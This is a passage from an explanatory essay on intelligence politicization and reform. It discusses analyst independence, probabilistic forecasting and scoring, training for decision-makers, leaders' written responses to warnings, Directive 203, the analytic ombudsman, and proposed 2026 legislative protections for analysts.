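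Policy officials sit on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee but do not help draft American estimates, so comparing the two countries gives a rough test of whether separating analysts from policy officials reduces errors. The classified American estimate on Iraq in 2002 included a dissent, but its main conclusions were as wrong as the British ones. This comparison can rule out only a large benefit from separation, because it covers a single issue on which the two governments shared intelligence.

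Lord Butler's review of the British failure proposed that the committee's chairman should be someone senior and "demonstrably beyond influence", probably in a last job before retirement. A chairman who expects no further promotion can work closely with ministers and has less to lose by contradicting them. The review did not recommend removing policy officials from the committee.

The Senate committee that examined Team B suggested a different division of labor: "Policymakers must define the questions, not the answers." This would let analysts learn what leaders need while keeping control of their conclusions. The approach works less well if the question is loaded, as Stephen Miller's request about Tren de Aragua was, although the analysts in that case still gave an unwelcome answer.

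### Keeping score

Leaders and legislators can make analysis worse through how they punish mistakes. Critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it warns more readily. When it raises a false alarm, they attack it for that, and it becomes reluctant to warn. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". The agency changes which mistakes it makes without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

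The invented figures below show the difference. An analyst reviews 100 authoritarian regimes that are about to collapse and 100 that are stable.

| Analyst | Collapsing regimes identified | Stable regimes wrongly flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After criticism for a missed revolution | 84 | 50 | 66 |
| After criticism for a false alarm | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| With better judgment | 84 | 31 | 47 |

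Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to state their forecasts as probabilities, score them against what happened, and use the scores to find out which training and management methods work. They argue that even a small chance of success would justify the expense. A $10 million program that might prevent a $10 billion blunder would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of that blunder by a tenth of a percentage point.

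Agencies have often adopted methods without such tests. New American analysts had to learn "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures for checking biases, but Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that there was no evidence the techniques worked. Dhami, Mandel and a colleague later tested one of them on 50 intelligence analysts. It requires analysts to list rival explanations and look for evidence against each. The technique did little to reduce bias and may have made the analysts' judgments less consistent. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, argue that analysts should assess uncertainty, and that methods designed to eliminate it can make estimates less accurate and less useful.

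Training in probability has done better. In the forecasting tournament that began in 2011, organizers randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson of about an hour. Trained volunteers scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones, depending on the year. But the volunteers had time to think and regular feedback, and ministers have little of either.

### Training the people who decide

Friedman's survey included a randomized trial of a two-minute reading about overconfidence, given to officials closer to the consumers of intelligence. The officials would have scored better by answering "50 percent" every time, and the reading closed about two-fifths of that gap. Its short length also partly addresses Betts's objection that leaders have no time for such training.

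The trial tested officials immediately after they read the lesson, so their scores do not show whether the effect would last a month or survive a crisis. None of the officials was defending their own policy. This kind of training targets unmotivated bias, so there is less reason to expect it to help a leader who wants a particular answer.

Even so, a little less certainty could make leaders much more receptive to warnings. The warning in the earlier example should persuade a leader who is 95 percent sure of peace to take precautions, but not one who is 99 percent sure.

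Tetlock and Mellers also propose "adversarial collaboration" between leaders and their critics, in which each side states in advance what it expects to happen and which events would change its mind. Suppose one camp is 90 percent confident that China's aims are defensive, while its opponents think China is expansionist. The Chinese navy then acts more aggressively than the first camp expected. If such behavior is three times as likely from an expansionist China as from a defensive one, the first camp should lower its confidence to 75 percent.

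The Team B exercise would have suited this method. Pipes's panel and the government's analysts could each have forecast the number of Backfire bombers in 1984 and the growth of Soviet weapons spending. Within a few years, leaders would have had a reason to trust one side more than the other. Instead, the two sides argued mainly about Soviet intentions, and nobody could score those claims.

Tetlock and Mellers give several reasons why agencies and politicians might refuse. An agency that publishes its record reveals its mistakes, may lose to outside forecasters and may find that its critics are right. Politicians would have to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed attack. Few would admit to tolerating any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, but zero tolerance would require accepting unlimited false alarms. Some politicians may also prefer to use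 intelligence as "a useful tool" when in office and to attack it when in opposition.

Agencies have also abandoned such experiments. The Defense Intelligence Agency gradually stopped using percentages in the 1970s after the sponsors of the practice left, and an internal prediction market for American intelligence officers ran only from 2010 to 2020. Both cases fit Betts's expectation that reforms decay.

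### A written record of leaders' responses

Scoring only analysts leaves out the leaders who make the decisions, so a government could also require leaders to record how they responded to important warnings. They would need to record only who received the warning, how likely they thought the event was, what they decided and why. For example, a prime minister might write that she put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, below the agencies' estimate of 30 percent, because the source had exaggerated before, and that she would reconsider if the enemy called up its reserves.

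Such a record would make Betts's argument easier to test. An inquiry could use it to distinguish a leader who never read a warning from one who read it and had a reason to reject it. Memoirs and testimony are poor substitutes because, as Tetlock and Mellers note, people who know how events turned out find it very hard to recall what they thought beforehand. Entries covering many warnings would also show how often leaders were right to overrule their agencies.

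Leaders would have reasons to resist. A leaked entry could reveal secrets or end a career, and a president might avoid written warnings to avoid having to answer them. Staff might fill in the form with safe phrases. A leader who expected an inquiry might also act on every warning to protect themselves, which would bring back the problem of constant false alarms. Delaying release and including only the few gravest warnings would reduce these problems but not remove them.

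The idea has a precedent in American law. A president must sign a written finding before the CIA carries out a covert action, and must normally report it to the congressional intelligence committees. But that rule covers actions the president wants to take. When a president fails to act on a warning, there is no obvious point at which to require a signature, so Congress would have to define which warnings require one.

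### Legal protection for analysts

Congress tried to protect the objectivity of analysis after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a director of national intelligence and required the director to ensure that analysis is timely, objective and based on all available sources. It also required an official, now known as the analytic ombudsman, to whom analysts could bring complaints of bias or politicization.

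Directive 203 requires analysts to remain independent of political considerations and not to shape an assessment to support a particular policy or audience. Curlee adds that the current version strengthens protection for disagreement, so that drafters record minority views instead of hiding them.

An honest analyst can cite these rules when pressed to change a finding. The National Intelligence Council kept to its main finding on Venezuela in 2025 despite pressure from the director's office. But its leaders still lost their jobs, and the analysts might have resisted the pressure without the rules.

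The ombudsman's record is similarly mixed. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ODNI ombudsman, told the Senate Intelligence Committee about politicization in work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He reported that officials had altered or delayed analysis of Russia, and that some analysts were reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disliked the administration's policies. An ombudsman who criticizes both officials and analysts is more credible, but Zulauf's findings reached the committee two months after the election.

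### The proposals of 2026

Curlee bases her proposals on the weaknesses she saw in 2025. Directive 203 binds analysts but not the officials who suppress their work, and the ombudsman belongs to the office whose leaders may be exerting the pressure. She wants Congress to change the law in five places.

| Weakness | Curlee's proposal |
|---|---|
| The director can rewrite Directive 203, and agency heads can cite its standards as a pretext for withdrawing reports | Put the standards into law. Any recall or substantive revision would need written reasons, preserve dissents and go to the intelligence committees |
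| The ombudsman reports to the director's office | Give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections and a direct line to the committees, with written notice before any removal |
| Leaders can dismiss senior analysts over a finding | Notify Congress in writing when the council's chair or a national intelligence officer is removed, and have the ombudsman review the case |
| The White House can publish documents of unknown origin | Require every released document to name its originating office and date |
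| Agency heads can ignore the panel that hears appeals in whistleblower cases over security clearances | Make the panel's findings binding, and ban revocations for protected activity or in bulk against former officials |

Most of these measures would make interference visible without forbidding it. A director could still overrule analysts, but "not in the dark", as Curlee puts it. The limits on clearance revocations go further, because they would take a decision away from an agency head.

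Stronger protection would make it harder to remove analysts who really are biased or incompetent, and the Trump administration says those are the analysts it has been removing. If an ombudsman reported directly to Congress, whichever party controls the committees could use the office for partisan attacks. Agency heads might also avoid the paperwork by commissioning fewer formal estimates and relying on informal briefings, which leave less to revise or recall.

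Congress will have a chance to examine the problem in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Jim Himes plans House inquiries into retaliatory dismissals and self-censorship. According to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), he is also trying to declassify internal reporting on the effects of the dismissals. The committee will also examine covert operations abroad and the administration's ties to intelligence contractors. In *Trump needs to know who never got heard*, Oktenli (2026) wants Congress to ask whether CIA specialists can challenge an estimate before it reaches the president.

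An inquiry could settle questions that outsiders cannot, such as whether drafts on politically sensitive subjects became softer after the dismissals. But Himes has already said he will "tell the story of the patriots who were fired", which suggests he has reached a conclusion about at least some of the cases. The lesson of Team B applies to him too, and his findings will be more persuasive if Republicans help choose the witnesses and documents.

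### Leaders who do not want the information

None of these reforms can make a president believe a report, or even read it. Nixon stopped reading his daily summary, so improving it with a devil's advocate or a scoring system could not have influenced him. Organized disagreement, training and closer contact with analysts work only if the leader is willing to take part.

Law can do more to ensure that the assessment exists and that someone with power besides the president sees it. If analysts keep their jobs and their dissents go to Congress, a president who ignores a warning faces legislators who know about it and can hold hearings and withhold money. Judges can sometimes act too when a president's legal power depends on a fact. The National Intelligence Council's finding on Tren de Aragua weakened the administration's case in court for using the Alien Enemies Act.

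Such checks work only if the other institution wants to use them. The Straits Times reports that the Republican-run Congress did little to scrutinize the state of the agencies in the first two years of Trump's second term. Trump could also veto any of Curlee's proposals, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Curlee doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, and hopes mainly to make such attacks harder.

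Voters can punish a leader without anyone else's cooperation. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that nearly three in four voters called the Iran war a major factor in their choice in the November elections, and that Vice President JD Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war." But voters were judging how the war had gone. If Iran had left the Strait of Hormuz open, Trump would have disregarded the same warnings and might have faced no political consequences.
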